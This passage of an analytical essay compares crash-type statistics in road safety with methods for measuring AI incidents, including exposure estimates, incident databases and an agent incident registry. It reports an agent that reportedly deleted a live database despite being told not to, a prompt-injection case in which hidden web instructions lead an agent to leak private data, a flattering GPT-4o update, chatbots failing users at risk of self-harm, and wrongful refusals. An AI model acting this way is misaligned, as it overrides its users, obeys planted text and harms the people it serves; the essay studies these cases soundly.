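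The reviews disagree about the effect on total crashes. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that summarises research on crime prevention, Cohn and colleagues found no significant effect across 20 studies. Goldenbeld et al. (2019), in *Recent Evidence on Red Light Camera Safety Effects*, reviewed 18 studies from 2013 to 2017 and found a 12% decrease in total crashes, again with fewer right-angle and more rear-end crashes. The reviews could disagree even if cameras had the same effect on each type of crash everywhere, because the mix of crashes differs between intersections. Differences in method probably also account for some of the disagreement.

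Studies also disagree on whether cameras reduce harm. Cohn and colleagues found 20% fewer injury crashes. Gallagher and Fisher found no evidence that Houston's cameras had prevented injuries, and they estimate that the programme made the city worse off overall. Counting each type separately does not settle this, because the answer depends on how many severe crashes the cameras prevent. It does help with choosing sites, on which the two sides agree. Gallagher conceded to Morel (2020), in *You don’t have to put on the red-light cameras*, a summary for the American Economic Association, that cameras could work at intersections where right-angle crashes are frequent year after year. The Federal Highway Administration had recommended almost the same thing fifteen years earlier.

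### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes had opposite effects on different types of crash, which nobody intended or expected. When a driver brakes too hard, the wheels can lock, and the car slides and no longer responds to the steering. An antilock system releases and reapplies the brakes many times a second, so the wheels keep turning and the driver can still steer. The system worked very well on test tracks, especially on wet surfaces.

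Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, evaluated antilock brakes for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration by comparing vehicles that had them with similar vehicles that did not, using American crash data from 1995 to 2007. Their estimates for passenger cars are as follows.

| Change with antilock brakes | Fatal crashes, all roads | Fatal crashes, wet or icy roads | All crashes, all roads | All crashes, wet or icy roads |
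|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running off the road | +9% | +34% | +1% | +13% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | 0% | +8% | +8% |
| Collisions with other vehicles in which the car was at fault | −4% | −12% | −17% | −37% |
| Total | −1% | +1% | −6% | −16% |

The total number of fatal crashes hardly changed, with a 90% confidence interval from a 4% reduction to a 2% increase. But fatal crashes in which the car left the road rose by 9%, and fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals fell by 13%, both statistically significant changes. An analyst with only the total would have concluded that the brakes made no difference to who died, despite having good data and a narrow interval.

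When crashes of every severity are counted, cars with antilock brakes had 6% fewer crashes, because the large reduction in collisions with other vehicles outweighed the increases in other types. Antilock brakes therefore look useful or useless depending on which crashes the total includes, and neither total shows that they were associated with more cars leaving the road.

The mechanism remains unknown. In data from the early 1990s, the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes was about 28%. Safety organisations suspected that drivers were using the brakes wrongly, for example by easing off the pedal, and ran campaigns to teach people to keep pressing. The increase was smaller afterwards but did not disappear, and Kahane and Dang write that they have no convincing explanation for it. This makes the causal claim less certain than it is for cameras, where a simple account of drivers' incentives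 predicts both effects. An unmeasured difference between the cars or their drivers might contribute. Still, the effect was largest on wet and icy roads, where the brakes are most likely to activate, and was small and not significant on dry ones, as one would expect if the brakes were responsible.

Knowing which type of crash had increased also helped in judging the remedy. Electronic stability control, which counteracts skids, had reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in an earlier evaluation. Combining this with the 9% increase from antilock brakes gives 1.09 × 0.64 = 0.70, or a 30% reduction. The regulator had already decided to require stability control in new vehicles, and all such systems include antilock brakes. Totals for fatal crashes could not have shown that stability control more than offset the increase in run-off-road crashes from antilock brakes.

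### The cost of separate models

Splitting crashes by type leaves smaller and noisier counts, as it does with AI incidents. The 837 crashes in the Georgia study average about 140 for each of six types, and rare types would have had far fewer. The camera studies could still detect an effect on each type because they pooled many intersections over several years.

Separate models also take work to build and maintain. Colorado's transportation department has 38 categories of road segment and intersection, each with a model, called a safety performance function (SPF), that predicts crashes from traffic. Modelling four major crash types in each category would add 152 models, which staff would have to re-estimate about every five years. In a study for the department, *Evaluating Effectiveness of Crash Type SPFs in Safety Management*, Kononov, Williams and Thomas (2020) tested whether adding these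 models would be worthwhile.

The department's method already goes beyond totals. The first step is to check whether a site has more crashes, or more severe ones, than expected for its traffic. The second is a test of proportions, which checks whether any type makes up an unusually large share of the site's crashes. At one group of Colorado intersections, for example, crashes between a left-turning car and an oncoming one normally make up 20.1% of the total, so a site with 159 crashes should have about 32 of this type. If it has 55, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and engineers might consider giving left turns their own signal.

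The normal share of each crash type depends on traffic. On Colorado's rural two-lane roads, overturning vehicles account for 22.5% of crashes where fewer than 3,000 vehicles pass each day, and 11.7% where more than 8,000 do. Rear-end crashes rise from 2.8% to 10.1%. With one statewide average, the test would flag ordinary roads and miss abnormal ones, so the department uses separate normal shares for different levels of traffic.

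Kononov and colleagues built type-specific models for two-lane rural highways, urban freeways and two kinds of urban intersection, then applied these models and the existing method to the same sites. The type-specific models for crash frequency flagged 66 sites that the test of proportions had missed. At 59 of these, the total number of crashes was high enough for the existing method to flag the site. It would have missed the other seven, six of which were intersections with traffic signals. When they added models for the severity of each crash type, the number of sites the existing method would have missed rose to 15, ten of them intersections with signals.

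Two of their examples show why the methods disagree. One intersection with signals had 188 crashes in five years. Left-turn and right-angle crashes were both unusually frequent, but so were crashes in general, so no type had an abnormal share. The test of proportions therefore found nothing, although the high total revealed the problem. On a stretch of freeway, six of the 11 crashes (55%) involved a car hitting a fixed object such as a tree or a sign, compared with a norm of 12.4%. The test of proportions flagged this, but the type-specific model did not, because six such crashes in five years was about average for that much traffic.

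Kononov and colleagues count the freeway as a success for their method because engineers could remove the objects or put up a barrier. That may be good advice, but the share of crashes involving objects was high partly because other crashes were rare there. Drivers on that stretch did not hit objects more often than drivers on similar freeways.

They conclude that 152 extra models are not justified, and the figures support this for finding dangerous sites. Most of what the models showed was already visible in totals and shares. The remaining gap was largest at intersections with signals, which are also where red-light cameras are installed. The comparison did not test whether totals can measure the effect of a change to the road. It also does not support using totals without a breakdown, because the method that performed so well needs every crash to be classified by type.

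A total and a set of shares together contain the same information as a separate count for each type. Bhowmik and colleagues use this in a joint model, with one part predicting the total number of crashes in an area and the other predicting how they divide among eight types. On 2015 data from Florida, it performed about as well as the usual approach of modelling all eight counts at once, and it needs only one set of effects on the shares for each factor. Multiplying the total by a type's share gives the count for that type, which shows how a factor affects it. In the 60/40 example, the total stayed at 100 while type A's share fell from 60% to 45%, so type A crashes fell from 60 to 45, a 25% reduction that does not show in the total.

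## The case for measuring exposure first, and the case against rates

Researchers who study road crashes usually know how much traffic a road carries, but people who study AI incidents seldom know how much a system is used. Mengesha and colleagues think analysts should address that gap before they interpret incident counts. Other specialists object to rates as well as totals, because they do not believe anyone can work out how often AI systems fail from the failures that happened to reach the press or a researcher's blog. They treat public incident reports as cases to learn from.

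### Monitoring questions

Epidemiologists often study a disease without knowing how many people have been exposed to it, and with many cases unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues adapt epidemiologists' methods to AI. An analyst first writes a monitoring question that specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. For the pharmacy's chatbot, the question might be how many conversations with customers (subject) who ask about medicines (opportunity) contain a wrong answer (risk event) per year (timeframe). The analyst then separately estimates the number of risk events (the harm) and the number of opportunities (the exposure) for each of two periods.

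The confidence that an estimate deserves depends on its source, and there are four tiers of evidence.

| Tier | What the analyst does | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the figure from an authoritative source | A complete record exists, such as mandatory crash filings |
| 2 | Combines partial sources | No single source is complete, but several cover part of the question |
| 3 | Asks experts for a plausible range | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
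| 4 | Gives no estimate | The experts disagree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

The overall result has the same confidence level as its weakest estimate. Incident databases built from news reports usually give only a minimum estimate of the harm.

The trend in the rate, or harm per use, and the trend in exposure together place the question on one of four trajectories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
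|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

For example, "concentrating" means that fewer people use the system but each use has become more harmful. If either trend is unclear, the analyst calls the question unclassifiable.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main example concerns Americans who turn to chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues ask how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 involved a chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. AIID had only two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025, some of which were general warnings, so they relied on figures that OpenAI published in October 2025.

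According to OpenAI, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users each week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to their estimate of all American chatbot users, which grows from 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then used OpenAI's grades of its models' answers in difficult conversations of this kind to estimate how many responses were undesired: about 60% until July 2025, about 20% in August and September, after a new model came out, and about 8% from October, after an update.

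| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Undesired responses (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Undesired responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

They classify the trajectory as mitigating, with medium confidence. The label describes the risk of a single conversation, not the scale of the harm, which grew by an estimated 1.6 million responses.

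To allow for error, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and repeatedly drew random values on that basis. Harm per conversation falls by more than 5% in about 82% of these draws and rises by more than 5% in about 14%. Their method uses the difference, about 68%, as the weight that supports a classification, and divides it between the mitigating and escalating trajectories in the same proportions as the draws. This gives 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable.

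These percentages are less exact than they look because the factors of two and 1.5 are rough estimates. The simulation also treats harm and exposure as independent, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a share of undesired responses. If they overestimated the number of users by half, they overestimated both quantities, and the error cancels when harm is divided by exposure. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's grades of its own models. The exposure figures affect the result only by giving more weight to the busier months late in 2025. If use had been equal in every month of that year, the share would have been 40%.

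The rate also pools very different products. Mengesha and colleagues concede that they used ChatGPT as a stand-in for every chatbot and did not distinguish users by age, which may hide differences. Most of the widely reported suicides in which chatbots allegedly played a part involved teenagers. Companion apps, on which users talk to an invented character, are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with whatever users say. Suppose that companion apps hosted a tenth of the relevant conversations in both years, and that the share of undesired responses rose from 60% to 80% on those apps but fell from 60% to 33% on general assistants. The overall share would have fallen from 60% to 38%, which looks like an improvement for everyone. The method would have put it at 33%, because it applies ChatGPT's percentages to companion apps. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses for teenagers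 and for companion apps, which would also split the data, but by user and product rather than by failure type.

### Incidents as an epidemic

A partly overlapping group has tried to follow incidents month by month. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) correct the counts, then place each class of incident in one of six phases, which run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

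One correction accounts for late reports. If only half of a month's incidents usually reach the database within three months, and the database holds four incidents from a month that ended three months ago, the corrected count is eight. For autonomous vehicles, the average delay was 170 days. Another correction divides the count by a proxy for exposure. For autonomous vehicles, the proxy is miles driven in California. For deepfakes, it is the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub have given to eight popular deepfake tools, with older stars counting for less. The deepfake correction also uses Google searches to adjust for bursts of public attention.

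California law requires companies that test autonomous cars to report every collision within ten days. To check the method, Abraham and colleagues compared these filings with AIID's incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation between the monthly figures was only 0.12. The phases they derived from AIID matched those they derived from the filings in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch may arise because AIID's incidents included some from other states and some Tesla crashes in which a human was supervising the car. Still, the match was too poor for anyone to have reconstructed the official record from the press reports. Abraham and colleagues conclude that such models should inform a panel of experts but cannot replace one.

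The number of incidents was flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles driven each month. Abraham and colleagues infer that more driving, not more dangerous driving, accounted for the incidents. This may be right, but these data do not establish it. The p-value for the fall is 0.274, so a trend at least this steep would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the true rate were constant.

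The deepfake result depends on a much weaker proxy, since a star shows interest in a tool, not how many videos people made with it. On this measure, deepfake incidents rose to a persistently higher level in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The six-phase rules would label the period since then "endemic and mitigated". Abraham and colleagues changed the label to "endemic and unmitigated" because they knew of no outside intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level, a judgement that may be sensible but did not come from the exposure data.

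### What an exposure figure cannot separate

Measuring exposure does not by itself reveal opposite effects. In the pharmacy example, use doubled and the overall rate halved, so the chatbot's trajectory would be classed as mitigating. If the two failure types were monitored separately, wrong answers would be classed as mitigating and wrongful refusals as escalating. Dividing the count of each type by the same number of conversations leaves their proportions unchanged, so a total rate hides the rise in refusals just as a total count does.

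Mengesha and colleagues let the analyst choose the risk event, so their framework allows a separate question for each failure type. Potential users seem to want this breakdown. In a survey of 44 people who work on AI risk, 29 gave the highest possible rating to the need for better ways of estimating how different types of incident change over time.

Incidents still need to be split by failure type when better exposure data are available. Mengesha and colleagues also apply their framework to automated driving, where the Standing General Order provides a tier 1 figure for harm of 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that automated driving grew from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 crashes per million miles. The 2025 mileage depends on Waymo's share of all automated driving, for which they averaged two estimates, 49% and 68%. If the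 true share was 68%, the 2025 total would be about 137 million miles and the rate 7.5, still lower than in 2024. But the rate combines all reported crashes with injury or property damage, so it could have fallen even if one type of crash became more common per mile while the others became much rarer.

Exposure to deliberate misuse often can't be measured, because failed attacks seldom leave a public record. Mengesha and colleagues decline to classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or deepfake investment scams. They also decline to classify wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, because state and local police do not publish how many searches they run. Scams and political influence operations make up more than a third of the 148 entries in Atherton's summer list, so requiring exposure data would leave much of AIID without a usable trend.

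### Reports as cases

According to Paeth and colleagues, however, AIID's editors record incidents to make similar ones less likely, and they modelled the database partly on a catalogue of software vulnerabilities that gives each known flaw an identifier. For this purpose, a failure has to appear only once, with enough detail to be useful. If a chatbot makes the same mistake with thousands of people, the editors file further examples as "variants" of a known incident. A developer would learn little more from a thousand near-identical entries than from the first, but no one can calculate a rate without them. Similarly, Atherton's search of the Kosovan press for election deepfakes improved the collection of cases but distorted the count for the period.

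In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) present 487 records of events involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. They state more explicitly that none of their counts estimates how often agents fail, how risky a company's products are or how well a safeguard works. The main reason is that the records became public in very different ways.

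| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records (38%). If researchers had published twice as many demonstrations, and the same proportion of them had caused harm, the figure would have been 33%, although no agent would have been safer.

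The same problem can make a deployment factor appear to have an effect when it has none. In 336 of the records, a generative AI agent took the action itself, and Kumar and colleagues classify these records by how independently the agent was working.

| | Assistant | Human approves actions | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
| Share with real harm | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
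| Records from disclosures and demonstrations | 76 | 23 | 117 | 26 |
| Real harm among the other records | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |

Human approval may well make agents safer, but these records cannot show it, even though the second row seems to. Of the 25 records with human approval, 23 came from disclosures and demonstrations, which hardly ever involve real harm. Only 26 of the 59 fully autonomous records came from those sources. Among the remaining records, most events in every column caused harm, probably because harmless failures rarely become public.

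The results also depend on the largest source, an independent security research site that supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with real harm. Without those records, the overall share with real harm rises from 24% to 31%. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have affected what they collected and how they labelled it. However, they refuse to calculate a failure rate, even though an alarming one would serve their employer's commercial interest.

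They use the registry to find gaps in safety tests. In all 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a published test for agents, an attacker has hidden instructions in material the agent reads. The registry has 92 failures with no attacker. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to make changes. Even if such failures are rare, one is enough to show that a test limited to attacks leaves something out.

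### Investigating a single incident

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, explain how to investigate one event in depth. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's mistake back to cockpit conditions, supervision and the airline's decisions. For agents, they look for three groups of causes. System factors include the training data, the developer's standing instructions and the surrounding code. Contextual factors include the task, the available tools and the information the agent found. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent interpreted its situation or chose and carried out an action.

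Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends its user's private data to a stranger. This adds one incident to a total and one data leak to a breakdown by type. A causal analysis might show that the developer's code did not filter text from websites, that the user had given the agent more access to email than the task required, and that the agent mistook the hidden text for a request from the user. These findings suggest different remedies, which different people would have to carry out.

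Two chatbot incidents from 2025 could easily end up in the same category, perhaps "inappropriate output". In April, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes to its training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined badly. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI attributed to a change in the chatbot's standing instructions. Restoring the old instructions would fix Grok's problem but not GPT-4o's. Trout and colleagues make a similar point about "hallucinated", the usual label for a chatbot's false statements, since the cause could be corrupted training data, a manipulative user or badly written instructions.

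Causal analysis of this kind can also suggest where to look for opposite effects. Ezell and colleagues note that when developers reward a model for refusing malicious requests, they may also teach it to refuse harmless ones. Analysts therefore have a reason to count harmful answers and wrongful refusals separately after such a change, although they cannot infer the size of either effect from the mechanism alone.

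The difficulty is that an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, written reasoning, tool details and system documentation, and public databases usually have none of these. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, therefore ask experts to infer the potential and likely causes from public information, as coders do when they apply the GMF taxonomy. Even developers may not know the cause. Paeth and colleagues point out that logs can be incomplete or lost, and that it is not always possible to tell whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

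### Ranking causes

Once investigators have explained many incidents, they can count the explanations. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish analysing one incident from analysing many, which they expect to reveal patterns and recurring contributors. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) analyses 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components. Of these, 97 come from public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, and 53 from anonymised reports supplied by businesses. Every incident had a documented root cause and had either affected users or triggered an alert to on-call staff. Two researchers coded the incidents, producing a list of 23 failure modes with the frequency of each.

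Such a list ranks causes by how often they appear in the collection, which matches their ranking in the world only if engineers are equally likely to find and document each one. If causes A and B are equally common, but engineers document 80% of failures from A and 20% from B, A will appear four times as often. Requiring a documented root cause makes the individual explanations more reliable, but it probably favours causes that are easy to diagnose. Counting also becomes harder when an incident has a chain of causes. In the leaked-data example, an engineer might record the missing filter as the root cause, while a security team might record the excessive access to email.

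Aviation uses case reports alongside other data. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes voluntary reports as a way to understand the root causes of human error and as a complement to mandatory reporting and statistical monitoring. Kumar and colleagues say that NASA's voluntary reporting system for American aviation carries a warning that its reports cannot show the total frequency of events or a stable trend.

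To rank causes by risk, an investigator also needs to know how common each potential cause is across all tasks, including those without incidents. Suppose that 70% of an agent's incidents involve web browsing. If 70% of all its tasks involve browsing, those tasks are no riskier than the others. If only 20% do, a task with browsing is about nine times as likely to end in an incident as one without. The share of all tasks that involve browsing is an exposure figure. The company that runs the agent could find it in its logs, but a public collection of incidents does not contain it.

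## Whether automated driving changes crash types in opposite directions

Robotaxis offer the best available test of whether one deployment factor can push different types of AI incident in opposite directions. The factor here is the use of an automated driving system (ADS) instead of a human driver. Crash reports under the Standing General Order are mandatory, and Waymo publishes how far its cars drive with nobody at the wheel, so researchers can calculate a rate for each type of crash and compare it with the rate for human drivers in the same cities.

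Automated driving could plausibly reduce some types of crash and increase others. An automated driving system (ADS) might stop for things that a person would drive past, and the driver behind may not be ready, as happened with red-light cameras. Early records seemed to fit this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites an analysis by Favarò and colleagues of California's crash reports from 2014 to early 2017. In most of those crashes, another vehicle hit the automated car from behind, usually when the automated car was stationary or barely moving.

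*Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2021) makes a better comparison, though a small one, using 180 crashes of test vehicles in San Francisco, 96 in autonomous mode and 84 with a person driving. Rear-end crashes made up 59% of the crashes in autonomous mode (57) and 40% of those with a person driving (34). These shares are consistent with either opposite effects on the two crash types or a reduction in both, depending on how far the vehicles drove in each mode. If they covered the same distance in both modes, automation raised the rate of rear-end crashes by 68% and cut the rate of all others by 22%. If they drove twice as far in autonomous mode, automation cut the rate of rear-end crashes by 16% and the rate of all others by 61%.

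### Crash rates by type

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is Waymo's own analysis of 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver. It divides the crashes into eleven groups and reports no statistically significant increase in any of them. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with injuries also fell significantly.

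The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research organisation, followed with an outside comparison in July 2026. Its main difficulty was that the two sets of records have different reporting thresholds. Companies had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, while human drivers fail to report many crashes that they should. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name on it.

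The analysis began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding those that happened off public roads, had a human driving or were not crashes left 736. Of these, 159 (22%) were judged reportable or possibly reportable, including 64 that involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Both rates exclude freeways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars.

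For each crash type, the first column of the table gives the number of crashes Waymo would have had at the human rate, calculated from the figures of Teoh and colleagues. The rate ratio is Waymo's rate divided by the human rate, so a ratio below 1 means Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

| Crash type | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
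| All types | 203 | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Rear-end, all | 64 | 19 | 0.30 | 0.19–0.47 |
| Rear-end, two vehicles: ran into the one ahead | 22 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Rear-end, two vehicles: hit from behind | 22 | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| T-bone or angle | 59 | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Sideswipe | 39 | 9 | 0.23 | 0.12–0.45 |
| Head-on | 6.7 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.14–1.38 |
| Fixed object | 6.5 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.02–1.09 |
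| Pedestrian | 4.2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Backing | 2.6 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.05–2.69 |
| Motorcyclist | 2.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |
| Cyclist | 2.5 | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Single-vehicle rollover | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | not given |

Only crashes with cyclists have a ratio above 1, and that ratio is based on just three crashes, compared with the two or three expected at the human rate. If Waymo's cars hit cyclists at exactly the human rate, three or more such crashes would still happen about 46% of the time.

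The human benchmark for cyclists may also be too low. San Francisco accounts for 32% of Waymo's miles in this study but 12% of the human miles, and Teoh and colleagues pooled all the cities when they compared crash types. Collisions with cyclists seem likely to be more frequent per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. If so, human drivers covering Waymo's routes would have had more than two or three such collisions.

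More recent figures strongly suggest the opposite. Waymo's running comparison, updated to June 2026, counts only crashes with injuries. It shows 86% fewer such crashes with cyclists than the human benchmark, a difference of 56, which works out at about nine crashes instead of 65. For motorcyclists the reduction is 82%, or about eight crashes instead of 44. Waymo is reporting on its own product, and its figures don't show whether minor collisions with bicycles have become more common, but they make a rise in serious ones very unlikely.

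The effect on the other rare crash types is still uncertain. The interval for backing crashes runs from a 95% reduction to a rate 2.7 times the human one, so 50 million miles were too few to reveal a doubling. Teoh and colleagues found no significant increase in any of eleven groups, but that finding has the same weakness wherever a group is small. It is also only partly independent of the results from Kusano and colleagues, because Teoh and colleagues took their mileage from that team and both teams used Waymo's reports under the Standing General Order. The two studies differ in their choice of crashes and human benchmark.

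### Differences between cities

The overall reduction varied by city. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

Different crash-reporting rules may explain why Waymo's cars seem to cope less well with San Francisco than with Phoenix. Arizona's threshold for a police report was $300 of damage and California's was $1,000, so a minor crash was more likely to enter the human count in Phoenix. Human drivers had 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 4.63 in Phoenix, but their rates of injury crashes were almost equal, at 1.27 and 1.33. For injury crashes alone, most of the gap between the cities disappears: Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in San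 Francisco and 81% below it in Phoenix. Those two percentages are rough because they rest on only five and seven Waymo crashes.

The injury figures are also skewed because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had no occupants who could be hurt. Jang estimated the size of this effect. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes in that comparison and in 66% of the human-driven ones. Among driverless cars with a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This estimate is approximate because cars with passengers may travel at different times and on different roads from empty ones.

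### Rear-end crashes

The two rows for rear-end crashes between two vehicles are the ones to compare with the red-light camera results. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did with human-driven cars. The interval for the 40% reduction just includes 1, meaning no difference, so the reduction could be chance, but any increase is probably small. If cautious braking causes some of these crashes, something else about the way the cars drive prevents at least as many.

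This applies only to crashes that a reasonable person would report. Teoh and colleagues found 262 rear-end incidents across all companies and judged 209 of them too minor to count. Light bumps from behind could have become more common without affecting the table, and nobody has a reliable count of how often human drivers experience them.

Two-vehicle crashes in which the car was hit from behind happened at a lower rate with Waymo than with human drivers, but they made up a larger share of all crashes (20% compared with 11%). Someone who had only the crash reports would see the larger share but not the lower rate, and might well wrongly suspect the same trade-off as with the cameras.

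Jang analyzed rear-end crashes with quasi-induced exposure, a method that uses the number of times a vehicle is hit, rather than its mileage, as a stand-in for how much it drives. Every rear-end crash between two human drivers has one striking and one struck vehicle, so the human ratio of striking to struck is 1. For driverless vehicles, the ratio was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), or roughly one crash in which the driverless vehicle hit another vehicle for every eight in which another vehicle hit it. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, but the interval runs from zero to 0.45. Teoh and colleagues counted two crashes of the first kind and 13 of the second, a ratio of 0.15, which is similar to Jang's overall result.

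A ratio of 0.121 could still hide opposite effects. If an ADS ran into other vehicles a quarter as often as a human driver and other vehicles hit it twice as often, the ratio would be 0.125. Waymo's mileage allows the two rates to be calculated separately. Its vehicles ran into others about 0.09 times as often as human drivers did, and were hit about 0.60 times as often.

### The mix of crashes at every company

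Cruise, a rival of Waymo that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, did not publish mileage that researchers could use for the same calculation. Jang therefore asked whether a crash, once it has happened, is likely to be of a different type if an ADS was driving. Answering this question does not require mileage.

The study reduced 3,773 reports under the Standing General Order to 2,450 separate incidents from 2021 to 2026. Only the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 could be compared with crashes involving human drivers, because the comparison group, a national sample of police-reported crashes, ends in 2024. A language model assigned crash types based on the companies' descriptions, with some errors.

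Driverless crashes were hard to select because companies recorded the type of operator differently. When a Waymo car has no driver, the company enters "none", whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only "none" gives 456 incidents, 455 of them Waymo's. Including remote operators gives 576, 79% of them Waymo's, but a remote operator may have been steering in some of the added incidents.

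To compare crashes of similar severity, Jang used two tests. The first includes crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. The second includes crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police, which is similar to the approach of Teoh and colleagues. Jang also varied how to treat tows and how to weight the human crashes, which gave six versions of the comparison for each of the two driverless groups. Two differences appeared in all twelve versions.

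| Share of ADS crashes divided by share of human crashes | Including remote operators | "None" only |
|---|---|---|
| Turn across path | 0.23–0.46 | 0.09–0.32 |
| Single vehicle | 0.19–0.56 | 0.16–0.42 |

In a turn-across-path crash, one vehicle turns across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic. If such crashes made up 10% of human crashes, they would make up between 2.3% and 4.6% of driverless crashes in the wider group.

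The single-vehicle result is more secure than the turn-across-path result. The companies' forms record whether the car hit an object such as a pole, so Jang could check the language model's answers and found that it assigned too many crashes to the single-vehicle type. Correcting the error lowers the ratio further, to between 0.16 and 0.48. The forms do not identify turn-across-path crashes in the same way, but their share would reach the human level only if the model had missed more than half of them. As a stricter check, Jang counted every crash with another motor vehicle as a turn-across-path crash if either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. The ratio stayed below 1 in the ordinary comparisons, at 0.57 to 0.76, but rose to 1.24 when the human crashes were weighted to resemble the conditions in which ADS vehicles drive.

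For each crash type, the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate equals the ratio of their shares multiplied by the ratio of their total crash rates. With a total crash rate 0.32 times the human rate, Waymo would have turn-across-path crashes at 0.07 to 0.15 times the human rate and single-vehicle crashes at 0.06 to 0.18 times. The single-vehicle range is consistent with the 85% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found directly. Waymo's rate for a crash type would exceed the human rate only if that type's share of Waymo's crashes were more than about three times its share of human crashes.

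A company's share of single-vehicle crashes can't be converted into a rate per mile if its total crash rate is unknown. If its cars crashed twice as often per mile as human drivers, a share ratio of 0.56 would mean 12% more single-vehicle crashes per mile.

### How tow trucks can create an opposite effect

Two other types of crash at first seemed unusually common among driverless vehicles. When Jang counted a crash as severe if either vehicle was towed, same-direction sideswipes made up 2.2 times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. For crashes with a reversing vehicle, the share was 10.3 times as large.

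A robotaxi with a scraped side and a broken sensor may be unable to continue by itself, so the company sends a truck, whereas a person would usually drive home with the same damage. Across all 2,450 incidents, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791, and the other vehicle was in 159. Damage can hardly explain this difference, because the automated vehicle was usually standing still when the other ran into it. Many minor crashes therefore passed the severity test only because of how companies recover their cars.

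Jang repeated the comparison, counting a tow only if it was the other vehicle's.

| Share of ADS crashes divided by share of human crashes | Either vehicle's tow counts | Only the other vehicle's tow counts |
|---|---|---|
| Same-direction sideswipe | 2.2 | 0.34 |
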